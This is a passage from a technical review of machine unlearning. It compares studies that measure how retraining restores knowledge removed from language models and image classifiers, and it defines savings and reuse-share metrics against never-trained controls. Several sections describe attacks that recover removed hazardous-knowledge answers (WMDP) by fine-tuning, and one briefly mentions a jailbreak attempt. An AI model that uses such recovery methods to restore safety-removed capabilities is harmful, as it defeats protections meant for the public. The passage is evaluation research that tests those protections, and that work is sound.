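The comparison also predicts that a model can recover facts that are missing from its retraining data. Withholding facts keeps the model from learning them again, much as HAT medium forces cells to rely on salvage. Deeb and Roger divided each forget set at random, retrained the unlearned model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. They chose facts that give little information about one another, so learning some shouldn't teach the model the rest.

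Their definition of complete removal uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The World Health Organization, for example, was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had contained that date instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

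Recovering withheld facts is good evidence that they were still in the weights, but failing to recover them doesn't prove that they were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some might not uncover the others. The test is also hard to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where it is difficult to find two sets of problems where practice on one doesn't help with the other.

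A model can sometimes infer even a fact withheld from its retraining data. For example, if it knows when a war took place, it can guess the date of one of its battles fairly accurately. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model recovered the fact or inferred it. An arbitrary fact can help distinguish the two, much as an isotope label distinguishes salvage from de novo synthesis. If an invented person's birthday is random and absent from the retraining data, a model can reliably get it right only by using information retained in its weights.

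Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that had never trained on the birthdays. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2 percent on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give about 25 percent. That was the best result across several training settings, so luck may explain some of the difference.

When models had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining restored much of the accuracy after RMU but little after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Yet all three methods left most knowledge from the original training recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a network only superficially and so is easier to reverse. If so, invented facts are a less reliable label than heavy atoms, which barely alter the chemistry they trace.

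Finally, removing the traces should remove the speed advantage in relearning. The cancer cells Kinsella studied similarly lost their extra drug resistance when they had nothing to salvage. To test this in a network, researchers would delete a suspected trace, check whether relearning becomes as slow as in the control, and then restore the trace to see whether the advantage returns.

Slow relearning could also mean that the deletion damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. A model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. An experiment on traces therefore needs a second comparison, with a model given an equally large change elsewhere in the network.

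All four predictions would also hold if training merely lifted a block, so confirming them would not show that networks do anything like salvage. Looking at which facts return is one way to distinguish the two explanations. Lifting a single block over many facts should restore them together, whereas with rebuilding, each fact's recovery should depend on how much of it survives.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) favor the first explanation in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They measured how close forgotten facts were to appearing in each model's output, then retrained the models on related facts. Their measure predicted how much each model would recover, but barely predicted which facts would return. They suggest that unlearning by fine-tuning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that relearning a few of them restores it for the rest. However, the measure may be too coarse to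 detect what remains of a single fact.

### Measuring the head start

Ebbinghaus's measure is now called savings. For a network, it is

savings = 1 − T(unlearned) / T(control),

where T is the number of training steps that each model needs to reach the same accuracy. To take invented numbers, if the unlearned model needs 150 steps and the control needs 1,000, savings are 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Savings of zero mean that the earlier learning gave no head start.

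Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, then compared the time he needed to relearn a list with the time he had first needed to learn it. Relearning took 58 percent less time after 19 minutes, about a third less after a day and a fifth less after a month. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, obtained similar results when Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning such lists.

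In another experiment, Ebbinghaus used something closer to a never-trained control. He read six series of 16 syllables a fixed number of times, learned them by heart the next day, and compared the time this took with the average of 1,270 seconds he needed for similar series that were new to him. After 64 readings he needed only 454 seconds, or savings of 0.64. After 16 readings he needed 1,078 seconds, or savings of 0.15, even though he no longer recognized the syllables. A model that fails every question about the forget set might similarly relearn it faster than a model that was never trained on it.

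It is tempting to read savings of 0.85 as meaning that 85 percent of the knowledge survived. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, show when this would be correct. Suppose that memory strength grows at a constant rate ν, so that learning a list for L seconds gives a strength of νL. If a fraction f survives and relearning takes L′ seconds, then

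νL = f·νL + ν·L′,

and so f = 1 − L′/L, which is the formula for savings. This depends on steady learning. Ebbinghaus's results fit that assumption well, but networks often improve quickly at first and slowly later. Savings above zero still indicate a head start, but savings of 0.8 need not mean that twice as much survived as savings of 0.4.

Savings also vary with the target accuracy that researchers choose. Psychologists found the measure unreliable when subjects had to recall a list perfectly, and later versions use a target such as 50 percent. Song and colleagues similarly count the steps until a model's average probability for the right answers reaches half of its original level. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a related measure called the Anamnesis Index, which accepts any accuracy within a chosen margin of the original. Index values near 1 indicate effective unlearning,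 and values far below 1 suggest that information remains, so a low index corresponds to high savings.

Savings can't be used when the facts are withheld, because the control may never reach the target. A second measure compares accuracies after the same amount of training:

reuse share = (A(unlearned) − A(control)) / (A(original) − A(control)).

A(unlearned) and A(control) are the accuracies after relearning, and A(original) is the accuracy before unlearning. With invented accuracies of 80 percent for the unlearned model, 30 percent for the control and 90 percent for the original, the reuse share is (80 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 0.83. A model that recovers only as much as the control scores 0, and one that returns to its original accuracy scores 1. Song and colleagues scale their internal measure between a control and the original model in the same way.

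Deeb and Roger calculate a simpler recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Because this rate doesn't subtract what a control can achieve, it makes some recoveries look larger than they are. On the random birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. But the model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent, which would count as a recovery rate of at least 31 percent. By this comparison, the two methods left little that the model could reuse.

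Both savings and the reuse share can be negative. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators that had unlearned one class of handwritten digits. After 50 updates of relearning, they produced fewer images of that class than the control did. In the same study's tests on photographs of faces, however, every unlearned model recovered more than the control.

The two models must also relearn under the same conditions. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, mattered more than step size. With one common optimizer, neither the unlearned models nor the control recovered anything, and another optimizer damaged all of them. Either result would hide a real difference between the models.

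Researchers should also check what else a model can do after it recovers. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), image classifiers treated with a method called SCRUB recovered the forgotten class within four or five passes through the relearning data, but then got every image from the other classes wrong. A classifier could get this result by giving every image the forgotten label, which takes no memory of the class.

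The choice of control can change the results as much as the unlearning method does. Suppose researchers want a model to unlearn Harry Potter and, to be safe, leave every fantasy novel out of the control's training data. The control must then learn about wands and wizards in general before it can learn about the ones in Harry Potter. If it needs 1,000 steps and reaches 30 percent, savings are 0.85 and the reuse share is 0.83, as in the invented results above.

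Suppose that another control was trained on all the other fantasy novels, and needs only 300 steps or reaches 60 percent. Savings fall to 0.50 and the reuse share to 0.67, although the unlearned model is the same. The difference comes from general knowledge of fantasy, which the unlearned model was supposed to keep. In the analogy, the first control corresponds to a cell short of PRPP as well as hypoxanthine.

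## The view that recovered knowledge never left the weights

If unlearning removes very little, fast relearning has a simple explanation. The knowledge may be intact but kept from the output, or it may be damaged with enough left for training to repair, as in salvage. Either way, much of the recovered knowledge would come from the weights rather than the new data. The best evidence for this view is that retraining also restores answers missing from the retraining data, an effect researchers noticed long before anyone tried to make language models forget.

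### Retraining some associations restores others

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported that a damaged neural network retrained on part of what it had learned also got better at the rest. Hinton and Plaut (1987) explained why in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They trained a small network on 100 associations, each pairing a random string of ten zeros and ones with another random string, until it recalled them all perfectly. Then they trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which impaired its recall of the 100. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same thing happened when they retrained it on only 10 pairs and tested the other 90.

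The pairs were random, so the network couldn't have inferred one from another. Instead, it stored each association across many connections that also stored the others. Learning the five new pairs pushed the weights away from their old values, and retraining on a few old pairs pushed them back, which helped the other old pairs too. Hinton and Plaut liken this to a camera that has gone out of focus. Comparing one blurred photograph with an earlier sharp one of the same scene gives a correction that works for all the camera's other pictures.

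In a toy network with two weights and one output, many combinations of the weights give the right output for association A, and they form a straight line when one weight is plotted against the other. Association B has its own line, and only the point where the lines cross satisfies both. If the weights are moved a fixed distance from that point in a random direction, a small step of retraining on A moves them straight toward A's line. Unless the lines cross at right angles, this step also brings the weights closer to B's line from more than half of the possible starting positions. As retraining continues and the weights approach A's line, fewer starting positions still give this benefit.

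For larger networks without a hidden layer, Hinton and Plaut calculated how big the effect should be. Let n_A and n_B be the number of ones in the input strings of A and B, and n_AB the number of positions where both have a one. If random noise has disturbed the weights, a small step of retraining on A should on average improve B by

n_AB² / (n_A · n_B)

of what the same step on B itself would achieve. When half of the digits are ones, this comes to a quarter. With 50 of the 100 pairs in retraining, each of those 50 benefits fully from its own step and by a quarter from each of the other 49, while a pair left out gains a quarter from each of the 50. The pairs left out should therefore improve

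(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

times as much as the retrained ones at the start. With only 10 pairs in retraining, the same formula gives 0.77.

This benefit occurs only because the weights started at a point with a special relation to the old solution. A network that had never learned the associations would not start from such a point.

The result also shows that facts can return together even when no block has been lifted. New learning had damaged the 100 associations, not blocked them, and they still came back together because they shared weights.

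The figure of 0.94 doesn't carry over to language models, because the calculation assumes random noise, whereas unlearning targets the forget set. Hinton and Plaut also warn that networks with enough training tend to use different units for unrelated items, so those items would share fewer weights. Experiments are needed to test whether a large model behaves like their small one.

### Facts kept out of the retraining data

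Deeb and Roger ran such an experiment on Llama 3 8B, a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights. If T is the set of facts used for retraining and V the set withheld for the test, they define the best unlearning method as the one that minimizes

max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after an attack that uses T],

where an attack is any procedure that starts from the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and E is the average over random splits. Retraining on T is only one such attack, and another might recover facts that it misses.

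Three of the forget sets contained facts the model had learned in its original training. One listed the years of major twentieth-century events. Another used questions from MMLU, the broad academic test, grouped so that T and V came from different fields. Yoon and colleagues cite business questions that the model could answer again after training on subjects such as chemistry. The third used hazardous-knowledge questions from the WMDP benchmark. Deeb and Roger cut these from 3,260 to 785 to remove near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, because training on either kind could have taught the model the answers in V.

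Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method had to remove the fact itself, not just one way of expressing it. They compared models that had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on the retain set. RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. The unlearned models were then retrained on some of the forgotten facts (T) and tested on the others (V). For every method and all three sets, they recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy on V that the original model reached with the same retraining.

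Guessing accounts for some of that. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model scored 65 percent on four-choice questions. A recovery of 88 percent would then mean a score of 57.2 percent. Subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores leaves 32.2 of the original model's 40 points, or about 80 percent, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

The need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the result either. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back much of the accuracy on the dates. Retraining often did so even when they left out the retain loss. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU model that RMU's designers released. Even RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, didn't prevent recovery, though they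 had to try many more training settings.

The random birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, were the exception. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining helped the model little more than it helped one that had never seen the birthdays. An early version of the paper had reported that retraining recovered the birthdays, but a reviewer's question about duplicate names revealed that some names appeared more than once with different dates. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods.

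So the view fails for at least some knowledge, unless the birthdays were still in the weights and retraining couldn't recover them. The model with birthdays stored in its frozen layers makes this less likely, because retraining restored most of them even though the block applied to only some people. However, Deeb and Roger needed many attempts to create that model, and they don't know whether blocks that arise in ordinary unlearning resemble it.

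If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, as they suspect, the view would apply only to knowledge from original training, which is usually what people want to remove from a large model. But the evidence for that limit comes from a single set of fine-tuned facts, and even those remained mostly recoverable after RMU.

Later experiments also tested models on answers missing from the retraining data, but varied what that data had in common with the forgotten facts. Song and colleagues retrained on related facts and again saw forgotten facts return that were not in the data. Yoon and colleagues found that forgotten facts could return even when the retraining data had nothing to do with them.

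### The same question about other people

Yoon and colleagues started with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all 200 fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They made it unlearn ten of them and checked whether it could still give their full names. Then they retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the ten authors, such as their birthplaces and occupations. The other asked for full names, in much the same words as the forgotten questions, but about authors the model had not unlearned.

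They measured similarity of form by counting edits. If d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into another, then

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

The questions about other people's names scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions, and the other facts about the same ten people scored 0.23.

Training on questions about other people restored far more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the same authors. In one comparison, the questions had restored 80 percent of the names after 23 training steps, while the facts had restored none after 47, even though those facts included the names. For example, the model trained on a sentence saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but still couldn't name the author born there. The pattern was the same for all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent,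 NPO and SCRUB), though with only ten authors, a single name changes the result by about ten percentage points.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into the name and the stock phrase before it, such as "The full name of the author is", and compared the model's average loss on the two parts. As unlearning went on, the loss on the stock phrase rose much more than the loss on the name. The forgotten questions and answers all use nearly the same phrases, so unlearning suppresses those phrases across many examples, but each name only in its own. The model fails mostly because it can't begin the sentence. Training on the same question about other people teaches it to do so again, and it can then produce the name.

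They also tested this without any retraining, by giving the unlearned model the question and the part of the answer before the name. It completed the sentence with the right name about 90 percent of the time. It had no new training data to learn the names from, and it could hardly have guessed the full name of an invented person. So for these ten names, unlearning had blocked the knowledge rather than removed it.

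Results from models trained to refuse fit the same account. Training models to say "I don't know" or to prefer refusals made the names disappear sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did, but almost all of them came back within a few steps of retraining on similar questions.

It is less certain that sentence form was the cause. The questions about other authors resembled the forgotten ones in wording, but they also asked for the same kind of fact, and the experiment can't separate the two. A result from Deeb and Roger also fits this explanation poorly. If unlearning goes wrong because it targets stock phrases, it should work better when the loss covers only the fact itself, but computing the loss on the year alone made no significant difference. Their sentences varied more than TOFU's, though, so there may have been less stock phrasing to target.

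Yoon and colleagues ran a similar test on Harry Potter, which the model knew from its original training. Text about Harry Potter had little effect, even though it fully or partly answered five of the ten test questions. Questions about Star Wars, Sherlock Holmes and other stories, worded like the forgotten questions, raised the scores a great deal, sometimes above those of the original model. Another language model assigned the scores by rating how well each reply answered the question, so part of the gain may come from a damaged model learning to write proper answers again.

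In a third test, the model unlearned a set of biology papers that included a review of enzymes involved in blood pressure. Sentences with the same structure as the review, but with nonsense in place of the answers, restored performance almost to its original level. However, the nonsense text still named one of the enzymes, so it wasn't entirely unrelated to the topic.

### The dispute over topic

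These results contradict findings from BLUR, a benchmark that Shengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. BLUR sorts retraining data by how close it is to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, the closest text describes the character, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant is *Lorem ipsum*. According to Yoon and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that closer text restored more of the forgotten knowledge, and concluded that closeness in topic was the main cause of benign relearning.

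Yoon and colleagues object that the comparison was uneven. BLUR trained each model for one pass through its data, and the sets differed in size, so models with larger sets trained for more steps. Recovery also goes up and down during training, and a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best score at any point. Most of the advantage of closely related text then disappeared, and on Harry Potter all three kinds of text did about equally well.

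The objection about training steps is convincing. Taking the best score is more debatable, because it favors runs whose scores fluctuate and can make real differences look smaller. The reanalysis also does not show that sentence form was responsible. On the Harry Potter data, the three kinds of text have similarity scores of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, which are too close to explain much. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, the scores are 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18, but the text closest in topic is also the closest in form. The case against topic therefore depends mainly on the experiments with the fictional authors and with Harry Potter, where the researchers deliberately varied form.

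If repeated phrasing causes the problem, varying it should help. Yoon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword the forgotten questions in many ways, then repeated the unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the new questions, retraining the model on questions about other people in the original style recovered none of the names. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer recovered them either. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the retained authors instead of 0.16.

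This suggests that rigid wording in the forget set made the original block easy to lift. The names may still be in the weights, though, because the new unlearning may have suppressed each name directly, creating a block that these tests can't lift. A harder test would be to retrain the model on some of the forgotten names and check whether it recovers the others, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays.

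### Damage that relearning can and can't undo

The experiments so far look at a model's answers. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also looked at its internal activity to see whether this activity predicts which losses training can reverse. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also loses what it should have kept, and reversible if brief retraining restores its accuracy on the forget set.

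They compared each model before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, using several measures of its representations:

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main direction in the original model and in the changed one. A value of 1 means that the direction is the same, and 0 means that the two are at right angles.
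- **Mean PCA distance** measures how far the average activation has moved. Let p_i be its position at layer i, plotted along the original model's two main directions. For a model with L layers, the distance is (1/L) · Σ ‖p_i(changed) − p_i(original)‖.
- **Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the pattern of similarities between inputs. For a set of inputs, K holds the similarity of every pair of activations in the original model, after centering, and K′ holds the same for the changed model. CKA is Tr(KK′) / √(Tr(K²) · Tr(K′²)), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. It is 1 if inputs that were alike in the original model are still alike in the same proportions.
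- **Fisher information** is the average squared gradient of the log probability of the right answer with respect to a weight. It is large for weights that strongly affect the output.

The main experiments used Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single unlearning request, accuracy on the forget set fell moderately and mostly returned with retraining. The representations had hardly changed, with PCA similarity and CKA both close to 1 in every layer.

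The differences became much larger after 100 requests in a row. The table gives the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The original model scored 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned → relearned | PCA distance on forget set, unlearned → relearned |
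|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

Accuracy after unlearning is a poor guide to whether the loss is permanent. In one test, a Llama 3 model fell to 0.4 percent on the forget set and returned to 76.5 percent after relearning, while another fell to zero and stayed there. PCA distance was a better guide, at least within one model, which recovered poorly when the distance was large before relearning.

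Xu and colleagues explain this by treating unlearning as a small change to each layer. The effects of these changes on the output approximately add up. A small change near the output can ruin the predictions even if the earlier layers still represent the input as before, which would be a block in the sense used here. Larger changes in many layers also interact, because each layer receives activations that earlier changes have already distorted. Eventually the old representations are gone, and brief training can't rebuild them.

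Most of the relearning in this study used the forget set itself, which supplies the removed material again, so other abilities are better evidence that something survived. At the middle learning rate, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6 percent to zero. Retraining on the abstracts and code raised it to 39.9 percent. That data can hardly have taught the model school mathematics from nothing in so short a time, so the ability must have remained in the weights.

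This is evidence that general abilities can survive an apparent collapse, but it is weaker evidence about the abstracts the model was supposed to forget. In another run of gradient ascent, retraining on entirely unrelated text raised accuracy on the forget set from zero to 65.7 percent. But a model that had never seen the abstracts would also predict much of their text correctly, because it would know English and how scientists write. Xu and colleagues don't compare their results with such a model, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from knowledge of the abstracts themselves.

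Some models were more accurate on the forget set than before unlearning, with the best reaching 83.8 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the models' representations. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had trained on the same text again.

Other results look more like partial damage. After 100 requests with NPO at the highest learning rate, accuracy on the forget set was 37.8 percent, and relearning raised it only to 57.0 percent. Accuracy on school mathematics had fallen to 1.0 percent and didn't recover at all. We would expect this if part of the knowledge survived and the rest had to be learned again, although more retraining might have restored more.

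We can't infer from PCA distance how much knowledge survived. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, recovered almost fully from a distance of 40, while a version of Llama 3 treated with NPO recovered just over half of its accuracy from a distance of only 1.3. The scale evidently differs between models. The measure also describes the average activation on a set of inputs, so a single lost fact might barely affect it.

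The two kinds of block also respond differently to prompts. The model produced the fictional authors' names again when given the first words of the answer. After 100 unlearning requests using gradient ascent, Xu and colleagues tried rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's restrictions), worked examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 percent, yet retraining restored it to 78.2 percent. Failing to extract knowledge by prompting therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

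Developers want a model to forget permanently without losing anything else. Xu and colleagues report one apparent case, using a method called WAGLE that changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. But accuracy on the retain set also fell considerably, by 14 points.

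They call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified, because they retrained these models on retained or unrelated text and not on the forget set. In the gradient ascent run whose accuracy had fallen to zero, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67.3 percent, while retraining on the same amount of retained text left it at 0.05 percent.

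## The view that much recovery is new learning

Retraining may also teach a model the removed material again. A capable model has a lot of knowledge that unlearning was meant to preserve, and it might use that knowledge to rebuild a lost answer in a few steps. If so, fast recovery alone would not show that any trace of the removed material remained. The analogous cell has no leftover bases but plenty of PRPP and raw materials, so it can quickly make the nucleotide from scratch.

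### What retained knowledge can supply

General knowledge shortens most kinds of learning. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (*Lost but not erased*, 2026) trained speech-recognition networks on German and then switched them to French. The networks reached 80 percent accuracy in French after 3,000 training steps, 30 percent fewer than networks starting from random weights needed. Some of this difference may come from the training schedule, which starts new networks with very small weight updates. But much of what a network learns about German sounds is also useful for French.

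A model can sometimes deduce an unlearned fact from related facts it still knows. Suppose a model has unlearned the name of Ben's father but still knows that Anna is Ben's mother and that Carl was her husband when Ben was born. If asked who Ben's father is, it will probably name Carl. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts the model retains, using a given set of rules. If the model has lost the fact but can still deduce it, the unlearning is superficial. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that two common benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, overlook this possibility.

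The facts that allow the deduction are in the weights, but they aren't traces, because the model learned them from material it was supposed to keep. A control model never trained on the unlearned material would also contain these facts and could deduce the same answer.

Even withholding part of the material during retraining doesn't help much in determining whether a model retained a skill. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some facts and tested them on others. If researchers did the same with multiplication problems, a model that could still add might learn the rule from the practice problems and apply it to the rest, passing the test without having retained anything about multiplication.

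### Classifiers that recognize a class they never saw

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to train real controls. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) asked whether a classifier that had unlearned one class of images, such as horses, could recover it without any images.

The classifier's feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers z. Its final layer, the head, then computes a score for every class,

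h(z) = Wz + b,

where each class has its own row of W, and the highest score decides the answer. The procedure leaves the extractor alone and retrains only the head:

1. Generate random lists of numbers and let the head classify them, until each remaining class has a large pool (500,000 in the ten-class test).
2. From each pool, keep the 500 lists that the head classified most confidently, with their labels. Also take the 500 it was least sure about, and relabel them as the forgotten class.
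3. Train the head on these lists, then test the classifier on real photographs.

This can work because the head tends to have low confidence on photographs of a forgotten class. In one group of unlearned models, the head's average confidence was 0.26 on such photographs and 0.96 on those it classified correctly.

Dehghani and colleagues applied the same procedure to networks that had trained without the class, using a standard design called ResNet-18. At first, these controls misclassified every image of the missing class. After the procedure, they recognized an average of 33 percent on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 47 percent on CIFAR-100 and 39 percent on TinyImageNet (200 classes). For one CIFAR-100 class, they recognized 80 percent. Their accuracy on the classes they had trained on fell by three to eight percentage points.

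The controls had no stored information about the class to recover, so they must have learned to recognize it by something like elimination. A network that can tell nine kinds of object apart has features that partly separate a tenth, and the procedure teaches it to use the missing label whenever no other label fits. On CIFAR-10, the controls recognized deer best (54 percent) and cars worst (12 percent), perhaps because a network trained on trucks classifies cars as trucks with high confidence. Controls given a new final layer, trained on real labeled photographs with the extractor still frozen, recognized the missing class about 80 percent of the time.

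The table compares the controls with several unlearned models on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over the ten classes. The last column gives the reuse share defined earlier, calculated using the original accuracy of 94.7 percent.

| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten class, before → after | Reuse share |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 0.0% → 32.7% | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% → 23.1% | −0.16 |
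| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 0.0% → 32.0% | −0.01 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% → 33.2% | 0.01 |
| Random wrong labels | 12.8% → 71.6% | 0.63 |
| DELETE | 0.0% → 95.2% | 1.01 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% → 96.2% | 1.03 |

A control network with no hidden knowledge of the class recovered as much as the SCRUB model, so SCRUB's recovery doesn't show that a third of the knowledge stayed hidden in the weights. DELETE and Bad Teacher both train the model to imitate another model's outputs. After either method, the class returns almost completely, which elimination of the knowledge can't explain. In a plot of one Bad Teacher model's features, the forgotten horse class still formed a tight cluster, while gradient difference had scattered it.

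The study's own score combines the gain on the forgotten class, f, with r, which is 1 minus the loss of accuracy on the others:

score = 2rf / (r + f).

Dehghani and colleagues then subtract the control's score for the same class, and warn that a high score means little if this difference is near zero. However, they report only the largest difference across classes in their main results, which makes weak effects look stronger. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the largest difference is 0.12, but the average over the ten classes is about 0.01.

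New learning can recover even more with a few real images. Another attack averages the features of five photographs to rebuild the head's row for the missing class. On TinyImageNet, a larger control network called Swin-T then recognized the class 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.8 percent for the original model, which had trained on the full class. Accuracy this high suggests that the control network had already trained on a larger collection of images, so it may have seen the class before.

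New learning also has limits. When five or ten classes were missing from CIFAR-100 at once, the procedure without images recovered nothing in the control. We would expect this if the procedure works by elimination, because "none of the above" no longer identifies a single class. Models that had unlearned the classes by fine-tuning on the others still recovered 45 and 61 percent. The researchers consider this version of the test fragile because it relies on guessing which uncertain lists belong to which class.

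A failed recovery doesn't prove that the capability was removed either. For one Bad Teacher model, the procedure restored 98.6 percent accuracy with ordinary random numbers but 0.1 percent when the researchers removed the minus signs from those numbers.

These results weaken the previous section's argument that recovery without any examples of the removed material shows the answer was already in the weights. The argument holds for a random birthday, which can't be inferred from other data, but a classifier can identify a missing class even if it was never trained on it.

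### A control that had already seen birds

Even a retrained model can be a poor control. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared twelve unlearning methods, including retraining, on a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs. They fine-tuned it on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and had it unlearn the bird class from the first and the gas pump class from the second.

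A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One was used to find the 20 features most specific to birds and the 40 most specific to gas pumps. Switching off a class's features in the original model cut accuracy on that class by at least 83 points and changed accuracy on the others by at most about half a point.

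No retraining followed. For each chosen feature, Jang and colleagues replaced the unlearned model's value with

unlearned value + α · (original value − unlearned value),

and passed the result through the remaining layers. If the network then gave the forgotten label, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class rather than deleted it.

This test classifies most methods as only suppressing the capability, and it classifies retraining the same way. The retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. On gas pumps it rose to 43.4 percent at layer 8 and 99.0 percent at layer 10. SCRUB's 100 percent on birds is therefore weak evidence that SCRUB only suppressed the capability, as was its recovery in the other study.

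Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's result to features learned in pretraining. The retrained model started from the ImageNet-21K weights and was fine-tuned without birds, so its pretraining had almost certainly included many images of birds. It is a fair control for what fine-tuning added, but not for knowledge of birds in general. The same problem arises with language models whenever the control starts from a model whose pretraining covered the subject.

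The test also supplies much of the signal it is meant to detect. Setting α to 1 would copy the original model's features, but the researchers set it to 10, which pushes each feature far past its original value. The extra signal comes from a model that has not unlearned birds. A network trained from random weights without birds might also respond to that signal, but the researchers didn't test one.

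EU-K, a method that resets some layers, stayed at zero throughout, which they count as effective deletion. This result could also mean that the reset layers no longer process the inserted features in the same way.

### Neurons that take over a lost concept

In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined where in a model a relearned concept ends up. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and disabled the top half. The model's F1 score, which is at most 1 and is lowered by missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.

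The concept of place names had been most concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining it was most concentrated two layers earlier. The neurons that came to represent it had tended to respond to related words before. One neuron that originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining.

The retraining data contained thousands of labeled place names, so the model could have learned them again from that data. Lo and colleagues compared disabling place-name neurons with disabling random ones, but in a different model, DistilGPT2. Disabling random neurons lowered its score from 0.443 to 0.219, while disabling place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The model recovered faster after losing its place-name neurons, but it also had less to recover. Lo and colleagues are also cautious about the role of related meanings. In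 DistilGPT2, most neurons kept meanings similar to their old ones whether or not they had taken over place names.

Whether such neighbors count as precursors depends on how a precursor is defined. In a cell, only the molecule's structure matters, so HGPRT can salvage hypoxanthine from any source, including purines the cell never made. By that standard, a neuron for "Egyptian" looks like a precursor of one for "Damascus", because it already performs part of the same function.

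For unlearning, however, it matters where the neuron learned "Egyptian". If it learned it from text unrelated to place names, a control model never trained on place names would have a similar neuron, and the neuron would count as general knowledge. It would be a trace only if learning place names had changed the neuron in a way that helps them return. Lo and colleagues had no such control model, so their experiment can't distinguish a trace from general knowledge.

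Plantinga and colleagues have since made a comparison of this kind, though with ordinary forgetting rather than unlearning. After the switch to French, their networks' accuracy in German fell almost to their accuracy on scrambled audio. The researchers then retrained them on German alongside two sets of controls, one that knew only French and one that had learned English before French. English serves as the neighbor because it is related to German.

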